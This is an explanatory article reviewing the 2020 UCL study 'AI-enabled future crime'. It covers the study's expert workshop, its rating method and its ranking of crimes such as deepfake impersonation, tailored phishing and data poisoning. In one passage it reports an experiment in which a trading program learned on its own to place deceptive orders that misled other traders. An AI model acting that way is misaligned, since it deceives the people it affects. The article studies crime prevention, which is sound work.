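# The 2020 UCL study "AI-enabled future crime" by Caldwell, Andrews, Tanay and Griffin

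## What was the study, and why was it done?

Matthew Caldwell and three co-authors at University College London (UCL) published "AI-enabled future crime" in the journal *Crime Science* in August 2020. The paper centres on a two-day workshop in February 2019, where 31 people from universities, business, police and government imagined crimes that artificial intelligence (AI) might make possible and rated how worrying each one was. They ranked audio and video impersonation as the most worrying. This is crime that uses deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not.

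Caldwell, Andrews, Tanay and Griffin call the study a futures exercise. It contains only the participants' structured judgement, with no statistics on crimes already committed.

### The authors and the Dawes Centre

Caldwell and Lewis Griffin, the senior author, both worked in UCL's computer science department and wrote the text together. Griffin also designed the ranking method. He reviewed the existing literature and organised the workshop with the other two authors, J. T. A. Andrews and T. Tanay. These three had already studied part of the subject from the attacker's side in a 2019 paper on doctored photographs that let several people pass the same automated face check.

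The Dawes Centre for Future Crime, part of UCL's Jill Dando Institute, funded the study. The institute specialises in "crime science", the study of how to prevent and detect crime. According to the Criminal Justice Alliance's *Charitable trust funding in the justice sector*, a charitable trust that funded work against crime helped to set up the Dawes Centre. The Dawes Centre's task is to work out how technological, social or environmental change might create new opportunities for offenders.

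In UCL's press release for the paper, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), Shane Johnson, director of UCL's Dawes Centre for Future Crime, argued that policymakers need to know about future threats in time to act before new "crime harvests" occur. Ekblom had taken the phrase from the criminologist Ken Pease and applied it to mobile phones in *Future Imperfect*, an article from the winter of 2001–02. Manufacturers designed the phones without thinking about crime, thieves soon took advantage, and only then did anyone try to add security or ask customers to take awkward precautions. Ekblom considered reacting after the harvest the worst approach. He thought it better to scan for new tricks and spread the warning quickly, and best to anticipate them.

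Ekblom also explained why anticipating crime takes imagination as well as statistics. Analysts can forecast the general level of property crime from the state of the economy or the number of teenagers. But a borough could not have predicted from such trends that burglars would use its new wheelie bins to climb garden walls and then store the loot in them. To foresee that, somebody has to "think thief", in Ekblom's phrase, and look at the new bins as an offender would. The UCL workshop did this for AI. Ekblom conceded that false alarms also do harm, and an exercise in imagination will produce some.

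Johnson has continued to make this case, including in *Facing the Future of Crime*, where he and Bowers point out that offenders exploit an opening much faster than governments can legislate against it. They give the example of smart doorbells and speakers, which collect sensitive data about a household. British ministers introduced security rules for such products only in 2023, when many were already in people's homes. In a wider review, *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention* (2024), Johnson judged that academics, police and governments had so far been reactive.

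### What counted as an AI-enabled crime

"AI-enabled future crime" distinguishes three ways AI can be involved in a crime. It can be the tool, as when a blackmailer uses it to fabricate a compromising video. It can be the target, as when a smuggler tampers with the data used to train an X-ray scanner so that the scanner misses weapons. Or it can be the pretext, as when a fraudster sells a security product whose supposed AI does not work or does not exist. These categories overlap. An attack on one AI system may require another, and a seller could use real AI to fake an ability that the product lacks.

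Hayward and Maas (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and crime*, an introduction to AI for criminologists, use slightly different categories from the UCL study: crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. The first two match UCL's categories of tool and target. The third has no counterpart in the UCL scheme, which always assumes a human offender. King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, describe an experiment that shows what a crime by AI might look like. Researchers built a simulated market in which a trading program learned by trial and error to place false orders that misled other traders, because this was profitable. A human trader who did this deliberately would be manipulating the market. When a program learns to do it unaided, it is hard to say who had the guilty intention that criminal law usually requires. Hayward and Maas have no category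 for AI as a pretext, so a fraud that merely exploits AI's reputation does not fit well into any of their three.

The UCL authors also defined crime broadly. They assumed that laws would adapt, so they included harmful acts that were not yet illegal, whereas King and colleagues had considered only offences punishable under English criminal law. The UCL list therefore includes AI-written fake news and the gaming of recommendation algorithms to steer viewers towards propaganda, which the authors acknowledged is often lawful. The broad definition suits a study that looks ahead, since legislators usually act after the harm, but it also means that the ranking does not predict which acts will reach the courts.

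The study covered the short to medium term, up to 15 years ahead, or until about 2034 counting from the workshop. The delegates also talked a little about what might come later.

### The review and the workshop

Before the workshop, the organisers collected real and predicted examples of AI's involvement in crime and its prevention from academic research, news, fiction and popular culture. They treated fiction and popular culture as a sign of what people were anxious about. They sorted the examples into three categories: crimes that defeat an AI system, such as breaking into a phone protected by face recognition; AI used to prevent crime; and AI used to commit it. They also gave each example one or more of twelve looser tags, including "robotics", "biometrics", "automated snooping" and "AI blowback". They merged some of the tags to form the workshop's themes, and gave the participants the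 examples as a slide deck.

"AI-enabled future crime" calls the event a sandpit, meaning a short residential workshop where people from different fields develop ideas together. Of the 31 delegates, 14 were academics from UCL, Bristol and Sheffield, in crime science, computer science and public policy. Ten came from the public sector, including the Home Office, the National Crime Agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, the College of Policing and the government's defence laboratory. The other seven came from business, including the face verification company iProov, the AI company Synerise and the British Retail Consortium. Most delegates worked in Britain, though three of the business delegates came from Poland.

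An introductory session brought everyone up to date on AI. Four themed sessions followed:

- Patterns and predictions
- Fake content
- Snooping, biometrics and beating AI
- Autonomy: vehicles, robots and software

Each themed session began with a briefing on the technology and on crimes the organisers had already thought of. The delegates then split into mixed groups of four to six academics, officials and business people. The groups could add crimes of their own, and they rated every crime for harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. The organisers' examples came first, so they probably influenced what followed.

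All this happened almost four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The best-known technique for making deepfakes at the time was the generative adversarial network, in which one AI system produces fakes while a second looks for flaws in them, and each improves by competing with the other. The authors thought a forger could already make a convincing impersonation that followed a fixed script, but not yet one that could hold a live conversation. They described general-purpose AI, which could do many kinds of tasks, as "a distant prospect".

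Text generation was advancing fastest. During the workshop, news broke that OpenAI was hesitant to release its program GPT-2 because it wrote such plausible prose. "AI-enabled future crime" cites the story in support of the delegates' view that AI-written fake news was highly achievable. By the time the paper came out 18 months later, OpenAI had also produced the far larger GPT-3. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 210*, a newsletter on AI research, noticed the gap at once and wondered how much these systems had changed the threats that depended on generating text, some of which the delegates had thought fairly hard to achieve. The question was fair for large-scale blackmail, which scored relatively low for achievability. It applied less to phishing (fraudulent messages that appear to come from someone the victim trusts) and fake news, which the delegates had already rated above average for achievability.

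### Earlier work on the criminal use of AI

Jack Clark had helped write the best-known earlier report on the subject, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Like the UCL study, that report began with a workshop, held in Oxford in February 2017 with specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It covered only technology that had at least been demonstrated or was plausible within five years. Brundage, Avin and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and so more common, to make new kinds of attack possible, and to make the typical attack more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

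Brundage and colleagues grouped their examples by the kind of security at stake. Automated hacking came under digital security, swarms of small drones under physical security and manipulated video under political security. Much of their report is advice. They recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers take seriously the harm others could do with their work, and that the field borrow good practice from areas such as computer security and bring a wider range of people into the discussion. The UCL authors agreed, and especially supported the call for wider collaboration. Their workshop put it into practice on a small scale, though devising countermeasures was not one of its formal aims.

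King and colleagues, whose article came out in the same month as the UCL workshop, reviewed published literature. In October 2017 they searched five academic databases for each area of crime in *Archbold*, the standard handbook for criminal lawyers in Britain. They included only acts that required AI and had either happened or were likely with existing technology, and they excluded speculation without scientific support. The search produced results in five areas of crime: financial markets, drugs, offences against the person, sexual offences, and a group made up of theft, fraud, forgery and personation. They found nothing significant in nine others, including money laundering, firearms and motor vehicle offences.

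Those nine blanks show the limits of a literature review, which can find only what researchers have already written about. A careful review also leaves out their guesses. The UCL delegates were free to guess, and they placed driverless vehicles used as weapons among the gravest threats when fully driverless cars were not yet on sale. Their evidence is weaker as a result. Several of the UCL entries are based only on discussion, while King and colleagues' article could cite a published experiment for its phishing threat, in which two researchers used machine learning to tailor messages to individual social media users and get them to click on links.

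The rating exercise added an order of priority. A police force could learn from Brundage and colleagues that both drone swarms and fake videos were coming, but not which to prepare for first. UCL's delegates compared unlike crimes on common scales, and some of them worked for bodies that would have to deal with such crimes. Caldwell and colleagues wrote that such exercises are speculative, so nobody should expect a single correct set of answers, and that each is best read alongside the others.

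### Publicity and influence

UCL announced the paper on 4 August 2020 in a press release whose headline called deepfakes the most serious AI crime threat. UCL described the delegates as "31 people with an expertise in AI", but according to the paper, the organisers had invited people for their interest and expertise in the theme of the event, AI and future crime. Some were certainly AI specialists. Others knew about policing, retail or public policy, and the organisers chose to open with a general briefing on what AI is. The mixture was one of the study's strengths, since a computer scientist may know what a system can do but have little idea what a fraudster would want from it. However, readers of the press release could easily have mistaken the ranking for a consensus of AI experts. The technology site Verdict credited it to "criminal scientists", which was also inaccurate.

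The number of crimes also differs. UCL gave it as 20. "AI-enabled future crime" gives 18 in its abstract and again where it explains the scoring, but then describes 20 one by one without explaining the difference.

UCL issued a policy briefing alongside the paper, and in September its Policy Impact Unit shared the findings with a police audience. In *AI enabled future crime*, a post for the British think tank the Police Foundation, Greatrix restored a caution that UCL had left out of the press release, that the results were speculative and reflected the participants' thoughts. As a precedent for the top-ranked crime, Greatrix cited criminals in Mexico who had extracted money by using actors, rather than fake video, to impersonate a victim's relatives.

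Criminologists still cite the study, as in *The New Actor*, a 2025 article on AI and criminal justice. Bowers and Johnson's list of crimes that generative AI might assist includes five of the six that UCL's delegates had rated highest. UCL had promised that the paper would be the first in a series on emerging technologies, and Johnson later co-wrote *A scoping study of crime facilitated by the metaverse*, which deals with shared virtual worlds, with Gómez-Quintero and colleagues.

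Influence on government is harder to demonstrate. The clearest example is *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by the innovation lab of Europol, the European Union's police agency. UCL's delegates had compared AI-enabled crimes with one another, not with war, disease or ordinary burglary, but Europol wrote that UCL had ranked deepfakes among the biggest threats facing society today. Europol's footnote leads to the press release instead of the paper, which may explain the mistake. Europol's concern did not depend on UCL, since the more than 80 law enforcement experts in its foresight sessions had also identified deepfakes as one of the most worrying trends in technology. The citation is good evidence that UCL's headline reached the agency, but it does not show that the ranking changed what any police force did.

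## How were the crimes rated and ranked?

The delegates rated each crime on four scales. After the workshop, the authors combined each crime's four ratings into one score and ranked the crimes by that score.

### The four ratings

The organisers chose the four ratings while reviewing the literature:

- **Harm** is the damage to victims or to society. One person's financial loss counts, and so does a loss of public trust in institutions. Terror counts as a form of harm.
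- **Criminal profit** is how far the crime achieves the criminal's aim, which might be money, terror, harm for its own sake or somebody's ruined reputation.
- **Achievability** is how feasible the crime is. It depends on whether the technology is ready, whether criminals can get hold of it, and how much data or engineering they would need. A crime that required very expensive hardware or classified information would score low.
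- **Difficulty of defeat** is how hard it is to prevent the crime, detect it or make it unprofitable. At one extreme, a company such as Google could block the crime without anyone noticing. At the other, every computer user in the world would need a biometric scanner.

The paper calls the last rating "defeatability", which is confusing because a high score means that the crime is hard to defeat. The authors sometimes add a reminder in brackets, but in their conclusion they use "defeatable" in its ordinary sense, for crimes that are easy to stop. The Dawes Centre later used much the same four ratings for cryptocurrency crimes, and the Police Foundation's *Crypto-currency enabled future crime* (2021) calls this one "difficulty of defeat", which is clearer.

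The organisers told the groups to rate each scale separately. A crime might be easy to commit but unprofitable, or hard to defeat but also hard to carry out, and a single overall judgement would hide these differences. The groups were to judge harm as if the crime had succeeded, even if they thought success unlikely. Achievability already covers feasibility, so lowering the harm rating of an unlikely crime would count feasibility twice.

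The delegates did not always rate each scale separately, despite the instruction to do so. The authors report that evading AI detection got a low rating for harm partly because the delegates doubted that anyone could do it.

### How the groups sorted the crimes

The delegates worked in six mixed groups, and every group had four grids, one for each rating. A grid had 16 squares in seven columns, with the least worrying crimes on the left and the most worrying on the right. The authors later gave each column a score:

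| | Least worrying | | | | | | Most worrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Number of squares | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each crime had a sticky note with a short name, such as "AI snake oil". The groups filled in empty grids over the sessions, moving notes when new crimes came up. They discussed each crime and agreed where to put it.

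This is a simplified form of q-sorting, a method that the psychologist William Stephenson set out in a 1953 book. The authors preferred it to putting all the crimes in strict order because it is quicker and easier. People can usually pick out the best and worst items on a list but compare the middling ones unreliably, and q-sorting saves them from spending much time on those. The delegates told the organisers that they found the method helpful.

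After the workshop, the authors turned the grids into a ranking:

1. They scored each crime from −3 to +3 according to its column.
2. They merged crimes that they considered similar enough, such as "drone swarms" and "autonomous attack drones", and took the mean of their scores.
3. They averaged each crime's scores across the groups.
4. They standardised these averages, which means that they rescaled each of the four ratings to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. A crime with a harm rating of 1.0 is therefore one standard deviation more harmful than the average crime on the list.
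5. They combined each crime's four ratings into a threat severity score.
6. They sorted the crimes by this score into eight levels, with most of the crimes in the middle levels and few at either end. They used levels to avoid "spurious precision", so crimes on the same level are tied.

### The threat severity score

The formula for the combined score is:

threat severity = min[achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + criminal profit]

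Here "min" means the smaller of the two sums. The authors treat achievability plus difficulty of defeat as a measure of how likely a criminal is to succeed, and harm plus profit as a measure of the crime's impact. They took the smaller sum to find crimes that were both likely to succeed and damaging, so a crime with only one high sum gets a low score.

Two imaginary crimes show the effect. All the ratings in this table are invented:

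| | Crime A | Crime B |
|---|---|---|
| Achievability | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Difficulty of defeat | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| *Likelihood (sum of the two above)* | 2.0 | 0 |
| Harm | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Criminal profit | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| *Impact (sum of the two above)* | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| **Threat severity (the smaller sum)** | **1.4** | **0** |
| Plain sum of all four ratings | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Crime A might be an easy and lucrative fraud, and crime B a devastating attack that few people could carry out. The authors' formula ranks A well above B, because B's great impact cannot make up for its lower likelihood. Adding up the four ratings would have put B slightly ahead.

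Taking the smaller of the two ratings avoids a problem with the common practice of multiplying likelihood by impact. Standardised ratings can be negative, so a crime that scored −2 for both would end up with +4 and look like a grave threat.

The disadvantage is that the larger number then has no effect. Crime B would still score 0 even if it were twice as harmful. An emergency planner who prepares for rare disasters might reasonably rank B first.

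For deciding where to spend money and effort, the authors suggest comparing harm with difficulty of defeat rather than using the ranking. They think the most promising crimes to tackle are probably those that are very harmful but fairly easy to defeat. Being easy to defeat lowers a crime's threat severity score, so some of the best opportunities for prevention could rank low.

### Weaknesses of the method

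The ratings are relative, so "high" in this study is not an absolute measure of danger. Each grid had a single square at the worst end, whether a group thought that all the crimes were grave or that none were. Standardising then set the average rating to 0, so a harm rating of 0 does not mean that a crime is harmless, and adding or removing crimes would change the ratings of the rest. The eight levels are relative too, since a bell-shaped ranking always has a few crimes at the top. The authors can fairly defend this, because they claim only to have shown the "relative severity of different plausible threats".

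Each grid had 16 squares, but at least 18 crimes remained after the mergers, so a group with one note in each square could not have fitted them all on one grid. The authors do not explain how groups dealt with this. Some may have put more than one note in a square, used extra grids or left crimes out. The authors also do not report how many groups rated each crime, so some of the averages may be based on fewer than six groups.

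The formula also lets high achievability offset easy defeat, although a criminal has to both carry out the attack and get past the defences. This raised the score of driverless vehicles used as weapons, which ranked near the top even though the delegates expected ordinary traffic barriers to work against them. The authors could have applied their own logic more strictly by taking the lowest of all four ratings. Crime A would then score 0.2 and crime B −0.5, which would halve A's lead. They concede that it was unclear how to weight the four ratings and describe their approach as "only broadly indicative".

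It is also debatable whether profit belongs with impact. It could count towards likelihood instead, because a crime that pays well attracts more criminals. In their later study of the metaverse, Gómez-Quintero and colleagues drew on the criminological theory that whether a crime happens depends partly on the risk, effort and reward that offenders see in it. They asked their experts to rate how frequent each crime would be, and did not include profit among their four ratings. They treated crimes that were both harmful and frequent as the greatest future risks. If profit moves to the likelihood side of the UCL formula, crime A falls to 0.2 and crime B rises to 1.5, so their order reverses.

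The delegates were to treat terror as a harm, but it is also the criminal's profit when terror is what the criminal wants. A terrorist attack can therefore score highly on both ratings for the same deaths and fear. Theft can overlap similarly, since the victim's loss is the thief's gain. The authors noted that harm and profit may mirror each other, and conceded that the harm and profit of large-scale terrorism are not really comparable with those of embezzlement.

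The definition of harm did not specify whether groups should consider the damage to each victim or the total damage across society. The groups seem to have given more weight to the total, since they rated AI-assisted stalking low for harm even though the authors call such crimes extremely damaging to the victim. The authors admit that all the rating scales were imprecise.

The crimes differed in breadth. Audio and video impersonation covers everything from a fake call to an elderly parent to a fake speech by a politician, while "burglar bots" are one narrow way into a house. Serious harm is easier to imagine from a broad category because it includes more ways to cause harm. The authors accept that this made comparison difficult, but argue that the grid's coarse columns helped to some extent. The columns do help with small differences, but a difference in breadth large enough to move a crime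 by two or three columns would still distort the result. Merging crimes also affected breadth, and the authors give only one example of a merger.

Thirty-one people took part, but each group placed its notes jointly, so a crime received at most six independent ratings on each scale. "AI-enabled future crime" acknowledges that this was too few for a detailed analysis of how the groups differed. It reports simple averages, along with the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the groups' ratings) as a rough guide to consistency.

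Standardising makes disagreement between the groups harder to see. If the groups agreed about harm but disagreed widely about profit, their high and low profit ratings would partly cancel out, leaving most of the averages close to 0. Standardising would then stretch those averages until they were as spread out as the ones for harm, so the less reliable profit ratings would count as much as the harm ratings.

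Other researchers cannot easily check how much any of this matters, because the authors released no dataset with the paper. Its data availability statement reads "Not applicable". Without each group's grids, nobody can properly recalculate the ranking with different weights or see which crimes divided the groups most. The reasons behind the ratings are also uncertain, because the authors kept no systematic record of the discussions. Their explanations of why the delegates rated a crime as they did are based on the organisers' impressions.

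A second panel would have been a useful test of the UCL ranking. Gómez-Quintero and colleagues asked a mixed European group and an international group of law enforcement officers to rate metaverse crimes, and the two groups gave largely consistent ratings. This suggests that expert ratings of future crimes can be fairly stable, at least for metaverse crimes, but nobody has shown the same for the UCL ranking.

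### Were there 18 crimes or 20?

The paper gives two totals that are hard to reconcile. In their analysis, the authors write that 18 crimes ended up with a rating on all four scales, but they go on to describe 20, of which six are of high concern, eight medium and six low. VICE's *Experts Ranked AI-Enabled Future Crimes, From the Most Threatening to the Least* (2020) reported 18, while UCL's press release gave 20.

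The published chart of the ranking also has 20 crimes, according to Argentum IT's blog post *Comparing the Relative Danger of AI-Aided Crimes*, which goes through the chart column by column. From the least to the most worrying, the eight columns contain one, two, three, four, four, three, two and one crimes. This matches the paper's descriptions, with six low-rated crimes in the first three columns, eight medium ones in the middle two and six high ones in the last three. If the authors standardised the ratings of 18 crimes and ranked 20, they must have scored two in some other way, but nothing in the paper suggests they did.

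## Which crimes ranked high, medium and low, and why?

Audio and video impersonation was the only crime in the highest of the study's eight levels, and forgery was the only one in the lowest. The table lists all 20 crimes from most to least worrying, with the main reason for each one's position. The reasons reflect what the delegates thought in 2019.

| Concern | Level | Crime | Main reason for its position |
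|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | Audio and video impersonation | High on all four ratings |
| High | 2 | Driverless vehicles as weapons | Achievable and very harmful, though barriers would stop many attacks |
| High | 2 | Tailored phishing | Profitable, achievable and hard to stop |
| High | 3 | Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Very harmful, but attackers need inside knowledge |
| High | 3 | Large-scale blackmail | Profitable and hard to stop, but technically demanding |
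| High | 3 | AI-authored fake news | Harmful to society and easy to produce, but hard to profit from |
| Medium | 4 | Military robots | Potentially very harmful, but secrecy made the ratings guesswork |
| Medium | 4 | Snake oil (fraudulent sale of supposed AI) | Easy and lucrative, but buyers can learn to check |
| Medium | 4 | Data poisoning (corrupting the data that trains an AI system) | Harmful and profitable, but trusted data is hard to alter |
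| Medium | 4 | Learning-based cyber attacks | Harmful and profitable, but perhaps not achievable |
| Medium | 5 | Autonomous attack drones | Very harmful, but physical barriers often work |
| Medium | 5 | Online eviction (cutting people off from essential online services) | Unprofitable on its own |
| Medium | 5 | Tricking face recognition | Mostly helps with small crimes |
| Medium | 5 | Market bombing (trading to damage a competitor, currency or economy) | Very harmful, but extremely difficult and expensive |
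| Low | 6 | Bias exploitation (gaming search or recommendation algorithms) | Already common and often legal |
| Low | 6 | Burglar bots | Small in scale and easy to block |
| Low | 6 | Evading AI detection | Vaguely defined, and delegates doubted it was possible |
| Low | 7 | AI-authored fake reviews | Each campaign does little harm |
| Low | 7 | AI-assisted stalking | Each stalker targets one person |
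| Low | 8 | Forgery (fake art or music) | Low in harm and unlikely to succeed |

The authors describe bias exploitation without reporting any of its ratings, so its reason in the table is an inference.

### The six crimes of high concern

Only impersonation did well on every rating. The other five each had at least one weak point:

| | Harm | Criminal profit | Achievability | Difficulty of defeat |
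|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High | High, but its lowest rating | High | High |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Tailored phishing | Just above average | High | High | High |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | High | Lower | High |
| Large-scale blackmail | Average | High | Relatively low | High |
| AI-authored fake news | Above average | Below average | Above average | Above average |

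**Audio and video impersonation** exploits people's tendency to believe what they see and hear. The delegates imagined a fraudster posing as an elderly person's child on a video call to get money, or imitating a voice on the phone to get into a secure system. They also imagined fake videos of public figures behaving disgracefully.

Researchers had had some success with software that detects fakes, but the authors thought it might stop working in the longer term. Fakes could also spread by too many routes to control. The only effective defence might be for the public to change its habits, for instance by distrusting video in general. The authors pointed out that this would also do harm. Once people know that some convincing recordings are fake, a guilty person can more easily dismiss a real one, which damages criminal investigations and trust in political institutions.

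Profit received the lowest of the four ratings because impersonators seeking money would probably find individuals easier to fool than institutions. The effects of a fake aimed at society as a whole were uncertain.

**Driverless vehicles as weapons** would extend a tactic that terrorists had recently used in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York. An attacker would no longer need to recruit drivers, and could strike several times or direct many vehicles at once. The authors acknowledged that attackers would first have to override the safety systems, which takes more skill than driving an ordinary van into a crowd. The delegates still rated the crime highly achievable, perhaps because they were looking up to 15 years ahead. They counted the terror it would cause as the attacker's profit. They thought the crime fairly easy to defeat because barriers and traffic restrictions work whether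 or not a vehicle has a driver.

**Tailored phishing** would use AI to research every target and write each one a convincing message, using details from social networks or copying the style of a sender the victim trusts. In 2019, fraudsters had to choose between sending the same message to millions of people, most of whom would ignore it, and researching one person to write something more convincing. AI could also vary the wording, record which versions people responded to, and use the results to improve later messages. The harm rating was only just above average because phishers usually want money.

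**Disrupting AI-controlled systems** could cause power cuts, gridlock or a breakdown in food supplies. Organisations often adopt AI for efficiency or convenience rather than robustness, and may not realise that a system has become critical. The delegates thought such systems were hard to defend. "AI-enabled future crime" adds that small, carefully chosen changes to an AI system's input can make it produce the wrong output, and that this weakness might never disappear entirely. However, an attacker would usually need detailed knowledge of the system, or even access to it, which lowered the achievability rating.

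**Large-scale blackmail** would use AI to lower the cost of finding people's secrets. Blackmail is profitable only if the victim will pay more to keep a secret than the blackmailer spent to discover it. AI could search the social media, emails and browsing histories of many people for weaknesses, and write each of them a different threat. If it found a hint of wrongdoing but no proof, it could fabricate evidence. Blackmail is hard to defeat because victims often keep quiet to avoid exposure, but the large-scale version would need a great deal of personal data and several AI techniques working together.

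A crude form of large-scale blackmail already existed without AI. Scammers falsely claimed to have compromising video from people's hacked computers or phones, and hoped that a few would panic and pay. Caldwell and colleagues suspected that very few did.

**AI-authored fake news** could include many versions of one story, each adapted to its readers and apparently from a different source. In large enough quantities, it could also crowd out real news. The delegates worried about its effect on elections and public debate. They thought it hard to defeat by technical means, partly because the boundary between fake and real news is vague. The authors considered education the most successful response so far, notably in Finland. Fake news was rated below average for profit because it rarely makes money, except perhaps by moving markets, and because its political effects are uncertain.

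### Why the other crimes ranked lower

Several crimes would have looked as serious as the top six if not for doubts about their feasibility. A terrorist with a military robot could do enormous damage, but armed forces keep their work on robots secret, so the delegates had little idea what such machines could do or how quickly they were improving.

The delegates had similar doubts about learning-based cyber attacks. Most existing attacks were either sophisticated and designed for one target, or crude and automated. AI might combine sophistication with automation by probing many systems at once and then attacking each at its weakest point. AI offered phishers much the same advantage, but the delegates were more confident in its ability to tailor messages than hacks.

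Almost anyone could sell "snake oil", or fake AI, because the product does not have to work, and the profits could be large. The authors cited an article about Iraq's continued use of fake bomb detectors as evidence that even governments fall for such frauds. Education and proper checks should make the crime easy to defeat, though fraudsters would have an opening until buyers caught up. The authors conceded that selling fake AI is arguably not a use of AI for crime.

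It is harder to explain why autonomous attack drones ranked three levels below driverless vehicles, since both were very harmful and fairly easy to stop with physical barriers. The authors report that driverless vehicles rated highly for achievability but do not give the drones' rating. The delegates may have rated drones lower, but that would be odd, because criminals were already flying drugs into prisons with remote-controlled drones, while fully driverless cars were not yet available.

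Burglar bots ranked low even though they seemed feasible. These small robots would enter a house through a letterbox or cat flap, then fetch the keys or open the door for a human burglar. The narrow task should make them easier to build than more ambitious robots. But each one would help with only a single burglary, and a cage behind the letterbox would keep it out.

Forgery came last because the delegates thought it would do little harm and probably fail. AI could produce digital images in the broad style of a great painter, but a forger needs a physical object that will fool a gallery or an auction house. The art world has also had centuries of practice at catching fakes. This reasoning works for paintings but less well for music, which the study included in the same category, because a forged recording need not be a physical object.

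### Crimes that scale and crimes against one person

"AI-enabled future crime" notes that the delegates worried most about crimes that could be committed at scale. They usually ranked severe harm to one person below harm to many people or to society, even when the wider harm was milder or poorly defined. Five of the top six crimes either affected society broadly or could use automation to reach many victims. The paper treats driverless vehicles as the exception, although one attacker directing a fleet of cars would also be acting at scale.

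The groups gave large-scale blackmail only an average rating for harm because it targets individuals, even though it targets a great many of them. Its scale raised its profit rating, since a blackmailer who contacts enough people needs only a few to pay. The same was true of phishing. Both crimes ranked high partly because the study's formula adds the criminal's profit to the harm.

AI-assisted stalking means using AI to follow someone's location and activity through social media or personal devices. "AI-enabled future crime" also includes related abuse in this category, such as coercive relationships and domestic violence. The delegates rated the harm low because each crime focuses on one person, and Greatrix repeated this reason to police readers.

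There is a reasonable case for the delegates' view. A phisher who automates an attack can reach thousands of people with little more effort than reaching one, but a stalker is usually fixated on a particular person and has no use for software that can follow thousands. "AI-enabled future crime" also notes that criminals can copy, share and sell digital techniques, so those who could not have invented a successful fraud can quickly adopt it.

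National figures give this view some support. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), in *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), estimated that 3.8 million people were victims of fraud in the year to March 2026. The Home Office's *Biggest shake-up of stalking laws in over a decade* (2026) reports that about 1.9 million people experienced stalking in the same year. Neither figure measures how often AI was involved, and fraud includes much more than phishing.

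But the 1.9 million figure is also the best argument against the delegates' ranking, because a crime with one victim at a time can still harm a vast number of people if there are enough offenders. British police now treat such abuse as a mass problem. Helen Millichap directs the NCVPP, a national policing centre for violence against women and girls and other abuse. In its *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment* (2026), she describes these crimes as harm "at enormous scale". She also warns that AI is creating new risks.

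Stalkers' tools can spread as easily as phishers' tools. TechRadar's *Huge stalkerware data breach sees 500,000 records leaked by hacktivists* describes how a hacker took 536,000 lines of customer data from a company allegedly behind several phone-tracking services. Such services need not use AI, but they show that one developer can supply a very large number of customers. "AI-enabled future crime" links its stalking category to a news story about a Saudi app that let men track women. An app available across a country is hard to reconcile with a crime that has "no meaningful scope for operating at scale".

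A count of victims also doesn't measure how badly each one suffers. The Home Office announcement includes a statement from the parents of Alice Ruggles, whose former boyfriend killed her after a campaign of stalking. The study offered no way to compare a death with thousands of small thefts.

Stalking may also be harder to stop than its low position suggests. Police recorded 143,704 stalking offences in the year to March 2026, according to the ONS, far fewer than the estimated 1.9 million victims. The Home Office acknowledged that prosecution can be harder when victims do not know they are being stalked, and covert monitoring by software could make this more common. "AI-enabled future crime" does not report how the groups rated stalking for difficulty of defeat or for profit. The profit rating could reasonably have been high, since the study defined profit as achieving the criminal's aim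 and many stalkers want control over their victim.

The delegates were probably right that AI would increase a phisher's reach more than a stalker's. That supports rating stalking lower for how much AI changes the crime, but the groups were rating harm, and stalking's low score is hard to defend on that scale.

### The influence of current events

The authors admitted that the news had influenced the discussions and ratings, mentioning anxiety about election interference, the spread of disinformation and the possible erosion of Western liberal democracy. They wrote that some of these concerns might prove "transient or parochial" within the 15 years the study covered.

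The top of the ranking fits this explanation. Two of the six high-ranked crimes involve fake content that could mislead voters, and a third resembles the vehicle attacks of 2016 and 2017. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) sees a similar bias in research on deepfake detection, which focused more on conspicuous political fakes than on the more common harm to private individuals.

News coverage does not fully explain the rankings, though. Reports of drones severely disrupted Gatwick Airport in December 2018, two months before the workshop, but attack drones reached only the fifth level. The Saudi tracking app was also in the news at the time, but stalking ranked close to last. The delegates seem to have responded more to news about threats to society than to news in general.

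The delegates' professional backgrounds may also have affected the rankings, as the authors acknowledged. The authors name no organisation that represents victims of stalking or domestic abuse, but their list is incomplete, so such a group may have attended.

### Which crimes should come first for prevention?

To help with setting priorities, the authors drew a chart that plots each crime's difficulty of defeat against its harm or profit, with bars to show how far the groups disagreed. The chart has four quarters. The examples below come from the authors' written descriptions of the ratings:

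| | Less harmful | Very harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to defeat** | Evading AI detection | Audio and video impersonation; disrupting AI-controlled systems |
| **Easier to defeat** | Burglar bots | Driverless vehicles as weapons; autonomous attack drones |

Most of the crimes of highest concern were both very harmful and hard to defeat. The authors advised giving priority to crimes that are very harmful but easier to defeat. A government that followed this advice would deal with attack drones, which were in the fifth level, before impersonation, which was in the first.

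The logic is sensible, since money spent on a problem with a known solution may prevent more harm than the same amount spent on one without. But the chart does not show what each defence would cost or how much of it already exists. Many cities had installed traffic barriers by 2019, and another barrier may add little where the most crowded places already have them. Difficulty is also a poor reason to neglect a crime, since research might make it easier to defeat.

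The chart also leaves out achievability. A crime could be devastating and easy to prevent, yet so difficult to commit that preventing it would save nobody. Traffic barriers largely avoid this problem because they also stop vehicles with human drivers, so they give a city some protection even if terrorists never use a driverless car.

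## How well has the ranking matched AI-enabled crime since 2020?

Audio and video impersonation, which the delegates ranked first, has become an established method of fraud. Using driverless vehicles as weapons ranked joint second, but nobody appears to have done it. The list also did not include AI-made sexual images, which are now one of AI's best-documented harms.

### What would be a fair test?

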